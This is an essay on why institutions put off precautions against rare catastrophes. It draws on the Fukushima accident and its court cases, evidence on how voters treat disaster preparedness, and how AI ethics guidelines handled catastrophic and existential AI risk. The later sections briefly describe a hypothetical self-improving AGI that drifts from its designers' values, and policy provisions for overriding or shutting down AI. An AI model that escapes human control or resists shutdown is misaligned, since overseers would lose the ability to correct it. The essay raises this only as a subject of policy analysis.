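*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012), from a commission appointed by Japan's parliament, called the accident "manmade" and said that all its direct causes had been foreseeable. The plant's operator, TEPCO, and the regulator, NISA, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity, but NISA issued no regulation on the matter and TEPCO took no protective steps.

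The commission also found that NISA had told power companies they did not need to consider a station blackout, a complete loss of AC power, because the probability was small and other measures were in place. NISA then asked the companies, which would have had to pay for any precautions, to write a report explaining why they did not need to consider it. The commission had to use its legal powers to get this evidence after NISA failed to answer several requests.

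According to NAIIC, TEPCO also used probability selectively. It cited a biased calculation as evidence that a large tsunami was unlikely, but when probabilistic methods might have supported new defences, it objected that the methods were technically too uncertain. The commission thought that a sound company would act on any danger with an "undeniable probability", even before scientists had settled the details. Taken literally, that standard would require action against almost any danger, so it is more useful if the cost of the action depends on how likely the danger is.

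Relying on small probabilities was especially risky for Fukushima Daiichi's power supply. The plant had several outside lines and many backup generators, but the lines ran from only two substations, both of which the earthquake disabled. Most of the generators and switchboards stood where one flood could reach them all. Multiplying their separate failure rates would have understated the risk of losing them together. Japanese plans for severe accidents made this mistake easier because they covered only internal causes, such as operator error, and left out earthquakes and tsunamis.

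Some of the protections the plant lacked didn't depend on forecasting a tsunami. After the attacks of September 2001, American regulators ordered nuclear plants to prepare for losing large parts of a site to fire or explosion. NAIIC concluded that the accident might have been preventable if NISA had passed these measures on and TEPCO had adopted them. This supports the case for resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor make for AI, since equipment bought to prepare for a terrorist attack could have cooled a flooded reactor. But it also shows that regulators may have to require such measures. Japan had left severe-accident measures to the companies since the early 1990s, and when regulators began moving towards binding rules in 2010, the companies lobbied to slow the process.

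### How strong the evidence had to be

Japanese courts have since disagreed about whether the warnings were good enough to act on. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former TEPCO executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. It found that they could have known of the danger and had failed in their duty to order defences promptly. In June 2025 the High Court ruled that they owed nothing.

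The High Court reasoned that if the executives could really have foreseen a wave over 10 metres, their duty would have been to shut the plant down, because the wave might come during the years it would take to build a wall. The court therefore required evidence strong enough to justify a shutdown even to the people most worried about its effects on daily life and business. TEPCO's two Fukushima plants produced about 23% of the electricity its region used, and fuel for a thermal power station cost more than ten times as much per unit of electricity as nuclear fuel. An assessment that was graded C and on which experts disagreed did not meet this standard.

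The shareholders had argued that TEPCO could have waterproofed the buildings in about two years. The court replied that engineers before the accident would have built sea walls first and used waterproofing only as a supplement. It may well be right about that. But it tied the duty to act to the most expensive response, so evidence that would easily have justified a cheaper one was legally insufficient. That may be fair when judges are deciding whether to impose damages that would bankrupt four people, but it would be a poor rule for a company deciding whether to buy pumps, or for a government deciding whether AI developers should test their models.

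The court also gave weight to the fact that nobody had felt the danger was pressing, including TEPCO's engineers, the academics they consulted, and the regulator. But a disaster with a 1-in-500 chance each year will seldom feel pressing, even though it can be just as destructive as a more likely one.

The judges wanted directors of nuclear companies to accept a heavier responsibility in future than before, and to act on less specific warnings. They wrote that records of past earthquakes would always be limited and that they did not expect forecasts of tsunami earthquakes to become much more precise. This reasoning is also a criticism of the three-year study, because waiting for evidence has little value if the evidence is unlikely to improve. TEPCO had no assurance that it would, unlike the astronomers tracking the asteroid YR4, who knew that further measurements would settle the matter.

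CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, an account by an anti-nuclear group, reports that in March 2025 the Supreme Court had already upheld the acquittals of two of the executives on charges of professional negligence. The court does not appear to have ruled on the shareholders' case by December 2026. MEXT's *前回審査会（第69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026), a list from Japan's education ministry, shows that in January 2026 the court made eight High Court rulings in residents' lawsuits final.

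In the residents' cases against the government, judges have mostly asked whether action would have prevented the accident. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the state was not liable, because a seawall built to TEPCO's 2008 figures would probably not have stopped the flooding. The real earthquake was far larger than the one in TEPCO's calculation and sent water over the site from more directions. One of the four judges dissented. An Osaka court followed the majority in September 2026, rejecting evacuees' claim against the state but ordering TEPCO to pay some of them (Zhang, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, Xinhua).

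If the majority was right about the wall, acting on the best available forecast could still have failed. The effectiveness of waterproof rooms and mobile generators would have depended less on the wave's direction, which makes such measures the better choice when a danger is credible but its details are unknown.

### Deaths from the evacuation and the reactor shutdowns

The response to the accident probably killed more people than the radiation. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer. The United Nations' radiation committee has found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to exposure. Fukushima Prefecture has recorded more than 2,300 "disaster-related" deaths, mostly of older people, from causes such as exhaustion, interrupted medical care and the strain of living in shelters. Some of these people had fled the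 earthquake or tsunami, so the evacuation around the plant didn't cause all of these deaths.

The worst single case was Futaba Hospital, where 44 patients died in connection with the evacuation. The *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012) of the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations blamed significant delays in the rescue partly on poor coordination at the prefecture's emergency centre. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues later studied five evacuated nursing homes and found that residents' death rate rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. The rate nearly tripled in the worst-affected home but did not clearly rise in another, which suggests that careful evacuation could have saved many lives.

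Too much caution therefore does not fully explain these deaths. Officials ordered the first evacuations without knowing how much radiation would escape, and they had neglected to plan for them. NAIIC reported that only a fifth of residents in the plant's host town knew of the accident when the first evacuation order for the surrounding area came. Some then fled to places with more radiation than the ones they had left.

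The decision to stop the other reactors is a clearer example of a precaution that caused harm. Japan had closed all of them by May 2012, and apart from two that ran for about a year, none restarted until August 2015. Power companies burned imported fuel instead and raised their prices. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that prices rose by up to 38% in some regions. They estimated that people responded by heating their homes less, and that this caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in very cold weather between 2011 and 2014. Their data covered 21 cities with 28% of the population. If the effect was the same elsewhere, the national total would be about 4,600.

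Higher electricity prices may not explain all of the deaths. The government was also urging people to save electricity, and in a separate study Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that these campaigns increased deaths on extremely hot days because people used less air conditioning. They attributed most of the fall in electricity use to such appeals and other non-financial pressures. The yen also lost value from late 2012, which would have made imported fuel more expensive even if the reactors had kept running. These objections weaken the case that prices caused the deaths more than the case that the shutdowns did, because the campaigns were a response to the power shortage.

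Neidell and colleagues counted the deaths caused by higher electricity prices, but not the accidents that the shutdowns might have prevented. The risk of those accidents can be roughly estimated. Running about 50 reactors for four years would have added 200 reactor-years of operation. At the worldwide rate of one case of severe core damage per 2,900 reactor-years, the chance of another accident would have been about 7%. If that accident had led to 2,300 deaths, the expected number of deaths would have been about 160, an eighth of the 1,280 deaths from higher prices in the 21 cities alone. The risk could have been well above the worldwide average at plants with weak tsunami defences, which is an argument for closing those plants first and keeping the safer ones open.

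Japan was badly placed to make that distinction in 2011. Its regulators had told companies to recheck their plants against earthquakes and tsunamis but had let TEPCO put off the work, and after the accident few people trusted their judgement. A new regulator had to write stricter standards, which took effect in July 2013, and then check the reactors against them one at a time.

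## Why institutions defer: weak evidence or weak incentives

TEPCO could argue that nobody had ever recorded a great earthquake off Fukushima, but American officials know that floods and hurricanes do billions of dollars of damage in a typical year. Even so, between 1985 and 2004, the US government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief after natural disasters and only $195 million a year on preparing for them. This suggests that uncertainty is not the main reason for delay. If it were, governments would prepare well for familiar disasters and put off only the rare, poorly understood ones.

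### What American voters rewarded

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for an explanation in election results. They combined records of votes, disaster damage and federal spending for nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties, covering the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each election they counted spending in the previous three years. Their basic model was

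vote share = county + year + β₁ damage + β₂ relief + β₃ preparedness + β₄ previous vote share.

The county term accounts for lasting differences between places, and the year term for national events such as a recession. The model therefore estimates whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose.

When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. One extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

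Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. In their data, 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a cycle, so the saving was $49.4 million, and the extra 1% of spending cost $6.7 million. Each extra dollar therefore saved

$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million = $7.37.

A levee keeps working after the next election, so the estimate also includes savings from later election cycles. Assuming 4% interest and 6% depreciation a year, the total savings came to about $15 for each dollar spent.

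The $15 is an average over projects the government funded, and the best project it turned down would probably have saved somewhat less. The margin of error on the 0.105% alone also gives a range of roughly $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return.

Voters rewarded relief only when it was paid directly to individuals. Relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than flood control did. Voters may therefore have been responding to the money they received, without preferring relief to prevention in general.

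### What voters say they want

Election results cannot show whether voters disliked preparedness or never heard about it. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021. They found that 69% wanted the government to prioritise prevention over relief, while 20% wanted the opposite. Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

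To check whether people also vote this way, Gilens and colleagues looked at 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness. Voters approved nine of them, or 82%, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. One more defeat would have put preparedness slightly below the general rate, so this is evidence that voters support preparedness about as much as other measures.

The survey and the election study are compatible, because people can want prevention and still fail to notice which politicians provide it. The researchers told survey respondents what each governor had spent, but real voters hear much more about relief, which follows a disaster that is already in the news.

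Voters may also doubt that preparedness works. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?*, a study of rural Malawi, Hartmann (2023) proposes that voters value effective preparedness as much as effective relief but have lower expectations of preparedness. An American experiment gives this idea some support. In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 people to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. Those given no extra information allocated $44 million to preparedness on average. Those who first read that preparedness could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion allocated only about $5 million more. People who had lived through a disaster did not favor preparedness more than others did.

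Politicians seem to underestimate this support. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but state legislators said they responded less to voters' views on preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, adds that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief. This belief can sustain itself, because a legislator who expects no thanks for a flood wall won't publicise it, so voters won't hear about it and the next election will seem to confirm the belief.

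### Credit that comes late or never

Even attentive voters find it hard to reward someone for a disaster that didn't happen. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) points out that the captain of the Titanic gets the blame for hitting the iceberg but would have got little credit for missing it. In the 1980s scientists warned that damage to the ozone layer would cause skin cancer. A critic later called the warning exaggerated, but the disaster never came partly because governments had agreed, in the Montreal Protocol, to cut the chemicals responsible.

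The benefits of prevention may also arrive after an official has left. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, its chance during a four-year term is

1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%.

An official who does nothing might have a 96% chance of leaving office before a catastrophe happens. If 25 officials in a row do nothing for that reason, the chance that a catastrophe happens during one of their terms is about 63%.

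Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, thinks nuclear war would be a disaster that catches leaders unprepared even though they had all the information they needed to foresee it. Rendall considers the annual risk closer to 1 in 100 than to 1 in a million. Each generation in the nuclear states gets the benefits of deterrence immediately and leaves most of the expected harm to later ones.

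The polls that Rendall cites are strong evidence that people put off dealing with dangers they consider likely. In two 2018 surveys, Americans estimated their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to 50%. Yet nuclear war seldom ranks among their main political concerns. In the 1980s, researchers asked people why they had not named nuclear war as the most important danger facing the country. The most common answer was that it was in the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now.

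Some people who answer "50%" may only mean they have no idea. Others may think nothing can be done, since in surveys Americans and Russians say they want all countries to disarm but doubt that it is feasible. Leaders can respond with what Rendall calls half-measures, such as negotiations that set ambitious goals and then miss them. The goals sound good in speeches, and the leaders who announce them will probably have retired before the danger arrives.

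Healy and Malhotra found that voters ignored even projects that a president started and finished within one term, which is some evidence against timing as the main explanation. But voters don't see the benefit of a finished flood wall until there is a flood.

### Shared benefits and unclear responsibility

Suppose a system for detecting new pathogens costs $10 million and prevents expected losses of $50 million, spread equally over ten countries. A country that builds it alone pays $10 million to save itself $5 million, so it has no financial reason to build it. If all ten share the cost, each pays $1 million and saves $5 million, but each would do better still by letting the other nine pay, which economists call free-riding. In *Thinking fast, governing slow*, Heerma van Voss includes such collective-action problems among the reasons states struggle with pandemics, climate change and threats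 from technology.

Free-riding explains deferral better in small countries than in large ones. The package of measures that Shulman and Thornley propose against catastrophes would pay for itself through its benefits to Americans alone, so the United States would have reason to fund it even if no other country contributed.

A government can also fail to make anyone within it responsible for a risk, as when the British health department assigned nobody to the lessons of Exercise Alice. Before the financial crisis of 2008, several American agencies each supervised particular banks or markets, but none was responsible for the stability of the whole system. The insurer AIG had taken on huge exposure to mortgage losses, and the federal agency overseeing the group, the Office of Thrift Supervision, specialised in savings banks. Congress did not create a council to watch for risks to the whole system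 until 2010. Health, security and technology officials could likewise each regard an AI-assisted pathogen as someone else's job.

A regulator with clear responsibility may still depend on the companies it regulates and come to serve their interests instead of the public's, which is called regulatory capture. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and up to 15% of its income came from the largest, Washington Mutual. A US Senate investigation found that the agency's examiners had identified serious problems at Washington Mutual year after year before the bank failed in 2008, but that the agency had done little to force it to fix them.

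Regulators can depend on companies for knowledge as well as money. Japan's nuclear regulator asked power companies to write the case for their own exemption from blackout rules. Most governments now need AI companies' help to understand frontier models. This dependence gives the companies considerable influence over what officials consider a proven danger, though it doesn't prove regulatory capture.

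### Overreaction and forgetting

People often respond to how vivid a danger is and give too little weight to how likely it is. Berger and colleagues describe an experiment in which law students said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in 100,000 for some students and 1 in 1,000,000 for others. Students were willing to pay more to remove the larger risk when the description was unemotional, but about the same for both when it described the death in gruesome detail. Cass Sunstein, one of the experimenters, calls this probability neglect.

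People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples. As a result, they tend to treat a rare disaster as impossible until one happens, and then to expect another soon.

Governments follow a similar pattern. *The Prevention Cycle* (Heerma van Voss, 2023) showed that the panic and neglect seen in pandemic funding also occur in other areas. US spending on counterterrorism, at home and abroad, rose from $16 billion in 2001 to $260 billion in 2008 before declining. Governments tightened financial rules after the crash of 1929 and again after 2008, but they tend to relax these rules once a crisis seems remote, which makes the next crisis more likely.

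Homeowners do much the same. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher, 2013) found that purchases of flood insurance in the United States jumped the year after a flood, then steadily fell back to their earlier level. Purchases also rose about a third as much in places that had not flooded but were in the same television market.

Part of this cycle is reasonable. A disaster can reveal that a danger is greater than people thought, and it is often cheaper to strengthen buildings while repairing them. But the risk of a flood doesn't fall because people have stopped thinking about it. Gallagher's results fit a model in which people learn from floods but forget past ones or know too little about them.

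Institutions can prepare despite these pressures. Bussell (2025) argues in *Shocks and Politics* that governments prepare for natural hazards when ruling elites have a motive and the state has the capacity to do so.

### A test for sincere uncertainty

An institution with poor incentives may still face real uncertainty, but outsiders can look at its actions to judge why it is waiting. If it is waiting because of uncertainty, it will fund research to reduce it and name in advance the evidence that would change its decision. An institution that is only using uncertainty as a justification will ask for more study without setting a deadline or saying what result would make it act.

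In the earlier calculation about waiting, a government that was sure to learn in time whether the danger was real saved 9.8 on average by waiting instead of paying 10 for prevention at once. A study that could settle the question would therefore be worth up to 9.8, and a government that refused to spend even 1 on it could not credibly give uncertainty as its reason for not acting.

Funding research does not by itself show that an institution is sincerely waiting for better evidence. From 1954, American tobacco companies funded research on smoking and health through a committee they set up, and they kept calling the question open long after public health authorities considered it settled. A sincere institution should therefore also commit to making a decision by a deadline.

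An honest institution can fail the test if it cannot afford research, as might be true of a small ministry. In other cases no affordable study would help, as the Tokyo High Court thought about tsunami forecasts. The hope of better evidence is then not a reason to wait.

Governor Newsom of California's record on AI is fairly consistent with deferring because the evidence was weak. After vetoing the 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, he asked experts for a report, and he signed a narrower law in 2025. Weak evidence is a poor explanation for a proposal in Congress that year to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, because the ten years did not depend on any finding. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

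Kapoor, Narayanan and Bommasani pass the first part of the test because they have founded a research organisation and plan to keep measuring whether AI can do research by itself. To pass the second part, they would have to say what result would justify stronger controls. The world does poorly on the first part. Shulman and Thornley estimate that it spends under $100 million a year on preventing AI catastrophe, which is very little for a danger that so many officials call uncertain.

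### When companies advertise the danger

TEPCO kept its calculation of a 15.7-metre tsunami largely to itself. AI companies, by contrast, have warned publicly about the risks of their technology, and the heads of three of them signed the 2023 statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics call this marketing, because the warnings advertise how powerful the products are and make the companies look responsible.

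In February 2019, years before ChatGPT, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, saying that people might misuse it. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, after reporting no strong evidence of misuse. The company got attention, but it also looked for evidence and changed its decision, as a sincerely uncertain institution would.

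Marketing cannot explain all the warnings. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Warnings can also be bad for business, because they invite regulation and alarm insurers. A warning can be both sincere and good publicity, and the speaker's motive is weak evidence of whether the danger is real.

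How a company acts when safety conflicts with its interests is a better guide to its sincerity. In May 2023 Altman suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The new position suited his company, though he may have changed his mind about the best policy.

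Competition can lead people to put off precautions even when they believe their own warnings. Suppose two companies would each earn 10 if both spent six months testing a new model. If only one tests, its rival takes 5 of its earnings, and the untested model costs each company 2 in expected damage. The company that tests ends up with 3 and its rival with 13. If neither tests, expected damage costs each company 4, leaving each with 6. Each company therefore ends up with more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both tested than if neither did.

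A rule that applied to both companies would solve the problem. But a government may fear that its own companies would then fall behind foreign ones, and companies can encourage that fear. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules could weaken America's lead over China.

Companies also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The industry is divided, but most of the early money supported fewer rules.

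In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. Members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel put the chance of a deadly or very costly AI disaster by 2050 at about one in three. Legislators who think voters don't care about AI safety may be mistaken, like those who underestimated support for flood defences. But they may be right to expect that acting on it would win them few votes, because few voters will ever hear about a safety test that stopped a dangerous release.

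## What AI ethics frameworks say about catastrophic risk

Governments, companies and researchers published dozens of AI ethics guidelines in the late 2010s, but most of these documents contained little or nothing about catastrophic risk. Legislators who neglect rare disasters can blame the voters, but the people who write ethics guidelines don't stand for election. Most guidelines also bind nobody, so their writers could bring up catastrophe at almost no risk to themselves.

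### A count of 21 guidelines

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 of the best-known guidelines and recorded which of 22 issues each one covered. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17, and safety in 15. Hagendorff thought the most striking gap was that none discussed existential threats or a malevolent artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

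Hagendorff's own sample includes a counterexample, the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Principle 21 calls for planning and mitigation of AI's risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their "expected impact", which is close to the rule of expected loss. Hagendorff ignored passing mentions of an issue unless a document was so short that it contained only passing mentions. By his count the Asilomar text has 646 words, so principle 21 should have qualified.

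OpenAI's 2018 Charter is a less clear case, because the words "existential" and "catastrophic" never appear in it. But OpenAI worried about a late race to build AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. A company would be unlikely to offer to give up its main goal to avoid a minor accident, so the Charter does deal with very large harms, though readers have to infer which ones.

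Hagendorff also included the Obama administration's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes a passage from it describing a "dystopian vision" in which humans end up "extinct at worst". The administration concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. Narayanan and Kapoor later made a similar argument for "no regret" measures.

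IEEE, a professional association of engineers, devoted a section of its 2016 guidelines to the safety of AGI and superintelligence, and the European Union's guidelines had a passage on long-term dangers. A row for advanced AI and existential threats in Hagendorff's table would therefore have had at least four marks, as many as the row he included for certification of AI products.

A weaker version of Hagendorff's claim is correct. Far fewer guidelines discussed catastrophe than privacy, and the White House officials raised it mainly to set it aside. When Hagendorff revised the study for a journal and added one more guideline to the sample, he still wrote that the guidelines left out AGI. He now thought the omission might be justified because the technology was speculative, but he added that guidelines could discuss banning some kinds of AGI research.

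### How the European passage shrank

The European Commission asked 52 experts, the High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), to write its ethics guidelines. Their *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, published on 18 December 2018, listed five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass as human, governments scoring citizens, autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns".

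In that passage, the experts wrote that the probability of such scenarios might be "very low" from today's perspective, but that the harm could in some cases be very high. Their three examples were conscious AI, AI that makes its own moral judgements, and an AGI that improves itself without supervision. In a footnote, they explained that a self-improving AGI might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had built those values in carefully. They recommended keeping such dangers in mind and investing resources in reducing the uncertainty about them.

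The passage had weaknesses. The experts called the probability very low, but they also mentioned "black swans", which they defined in a footnote as events whose probability science cannot compute. People conflate these two claims, among others, when they call a danger too uncertain. Only the third example clearly threatened humanity as a whole. The main worry about conscious AI was that the machines might suffer, and a reader who found that absurd may have dismissed the other two examples too.

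The group noted in the draft that this passage had been "highly controversial" and that members had not agreed on how much concern it deserved. The European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018) page reports that the draft had received more than 500 comments by the time the consultation closed on 1 February 2019. In one, the Center for Data Innovation (2019), a technology think tank, objected to the draft's "overall negative tone towards AI".

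The final guidelines, which appeared on 8 April 2019, kept a short passage on long-term risks under its original heading, although Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that the section had "disappeared completely", leaving only a footnote. The group still wrote that the concerns could have a high impact and that their development was uncertain. But it moved AGI and superintelligence into a footnote, adding that many people considered them unrealistic, and removed the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose its designers' values. It also replaced the recommendation to invest in reducing uncertainty with a call for "regular assessments", without saying who should make them or how often.

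The last change matters most. An assessment is easy to forget when nobody is required to carry it out, and the draft had recommended funding research, as an institution sincerely waiting for better evidence would do.

### Who wanted the passage out

The best-known account of the drafting comes from Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group who had worked on the passage. He conceded to Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely but said nobody should ignore them. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, though still the best in the world. He also wrote that they "ignore long-term risks", which is an exaggeration, given the passage that survived.

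Metzinger blamed industry for much of what went wrong. In March 2019 he showed the European Parliament slides listing 23 group members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, with only four philosophers in total. Klöver and Fanta included lobbying associations and counted 26 industry representatives, half the group. Metzinger defined "ethics washing" as holding ethical debates to delay or replace regulation.

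Metzinger's main example was the red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the fashion retailer Zalando, to list them, and they proposed several, including citizen scoring and research on autonomous weapons. According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document, and it did. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave a similar account, saying that industry members wanted to play down AI's risks and that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association Digitaleurope, got the term removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

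Different members opposed including long-term risks. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if these concerns stayed in. Neither gives a reason in the article. Floridi had argued in 2016 that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible, so he may have thought the passage made the guidelines look foolish. He had also agreed to join a Google ethics board, but he held his view of intelligent machines long before that.

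The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström worked with Metzinger on new text late in the process to try to save the passage. Häggström (2019) wrote in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that none of their text had reached the final version. He shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted his complaint that the group had "destroyed" the substance on long-term risks.

### What later frameworks say

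The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles a month after the European guidelines. One principle is that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe" and should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk" under conditions that include "foreseeable use or misuse". It does not mention catastrophe. In 2024 the member countries added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks "undue harm" or behaves in undesired ways. This provision is useful against loss of control if people can still override or shut down the system when they need to.

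UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence comes closer to addressing catastrophic risk. One clause reads, "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." UNESCO's member states also agreed that a human should make the final decision when the effects may be irreversible. Both clauses apply to a machine that chooses targets in a war, but they would do little about a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen, because a human makes all the decisions in that case.

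In its voluntary risk management framework, released in January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised developers to safely stop developing and deploying a system if "catastrophic risks are present", until they could manage the risks. This wording is stronger than anything in the OECD or UNESCO texts. But developers can follow this advice only if they know such risks are present, and NIST gave little guidance on identifying them.

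*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) contains draft guidance on managing catastrophic AI risks. In a 2021 concept paper, NIST had accepted that AI could have "low probability, high consequence effects" and that their combined risk needed managing. NIST also wanted guidance that organisations could act on and would widely adopt. Barrett and colleagues wrote theirs because they assumed that NIST might not have the resources to produce such guidance for catastrophic risks.

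Under one proposal, developers would look for ways people could misuse a system and rate the size of each possible impact on a scale adapted from one that NIST already used, with added factors that could make the consequences catastrophic for society. The proposal also called for a separate supplement for the most advanced general-purpose models. The proposal's answer to the objection that nobody can measure these risks was that developers who cannot estimate a probability can still document the steps they took to find and reduce the risk, and an auditor can check the record.

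Barrett and colleagues revised their paper after NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, and still found that the framework treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance. NIST went further in a July 2024 supplement on generative AI, which lists 12 risks, including easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

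Catastrophe has become a more common subject since then. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people have signed it. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, came out of discussions among more than 100 experts. Its first principle is "AI must protect human survival."

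OpenAI's chief executive also uses plainer language than the Charter. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that minimising harm "includes of course preventing catastrophic harm", but also "minimizing local harms" and avoiding damage to society. He gave the example of a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. He promised to "err on the side of caution" under uncertainty and relax restrictions as evidence comes in, rather than wait for someone to demonstrate a risk before acting. However, he didn't repeat the Charter's promise to stop competing, and wrote only that OpenAI expected to work sometimes with governments and rival projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

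None of these texts settles how much effort each kind of harm should get. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. Concern for every person covers both an unfair loan refusal and a pandemic, but it doesn't determine how a government should divide a budget between them. The Asilomar principle calls for effort in proportion to expected impact, but applying that rule requires estimating the probability first.

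### Four explanations for the gap

Hagendorff suggested that experts found existential threats unrealistic, that the people who wrote the guidelines came from the wrong disciplines, and that people writing about AI ethics preferred problems that have technical fixes. Metzinger's account of industry influence adds a fourth explanation.

The documents give most support to the first explanation. In a passage reproduced by the Robotics Law Journal (2016), the White House officials saw a "broad chasm" between existing AI and AGI, and noted that decades of attempts to cross it had made little progress. The European experts wrote in their footnote that many people considered superintelligence unrealistic. This explanation also fits the timing, since authors have written about catastrophe more readily as AI has become more capable.

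Metzinger also thought the danger unlikely, but he wanted the guidelines to cover it. He and his opponents seem to have disagreed about whether guidelines should cover improbable dangers at all. Hagendorff overstated how far experts agreed. He contrasted worried outsiders such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk with "real" experts who found the idea of strong AI rather absurd. Yet about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed the Asilomar principles, and the Future of Life Institute kept only principles that at least 90% of the conference participants supported.

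The writers' disciplines explain very little about which guidelines mention existential threats. Hagendorff thought that computer scientists had written most of the guidelines and that philosophers would have been more likely to raise such threats. But IEEE's engineers raised them, and in Brussels one philosopher fought for a passage on them with a mathematician's help, while another threatened to resign over it.

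Hagendorff's argument that AI ethics guidelines favor problems with technical fixes has some support. Researchers had developed methods for protecting privacy and detecting bias, and companies already offered tools for detecting bias. Only one of the 21 guidelines covered less visible harms of AI, such as energy use and badly paid data work, which software can't fix. But 15 covered the common good and 10 covered solidarity, neither of which has a technical fix. The attention may also have come first, with engineers building tools for the problems people already discussed most.

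NIST's history supports a broader version of this explanation, that authors prefer problems they can write instructions for. A standards body can tell a bank how to compare loan approvals between groups of customers, but in 2021 nobody could give the bank an equally clear procedure for ruling out a catastrophe. If this is right, better tests should lead more frameworks to cover catastrophic risk, even if estimates of its probability don't change.

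Industry influence is the best explanation for the missing red lines, which would have banned products and research. The evidence that it shrank the passage on long-term risks is weaker, because the two people reported to have threatened to leave were scholars. The case also counts against the suspicion that companies promote talk of extinction to distract from present harms, since half the committee's members came from industry and could have pushed to keep such talk in. Industry may have affected the passage more indirectly, by influencing what people considered realistic. The White House officials wrote that they agreed with the consensus of "the private-sector expert community" on the prospects for AGI.

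### Whether "safety" is enough

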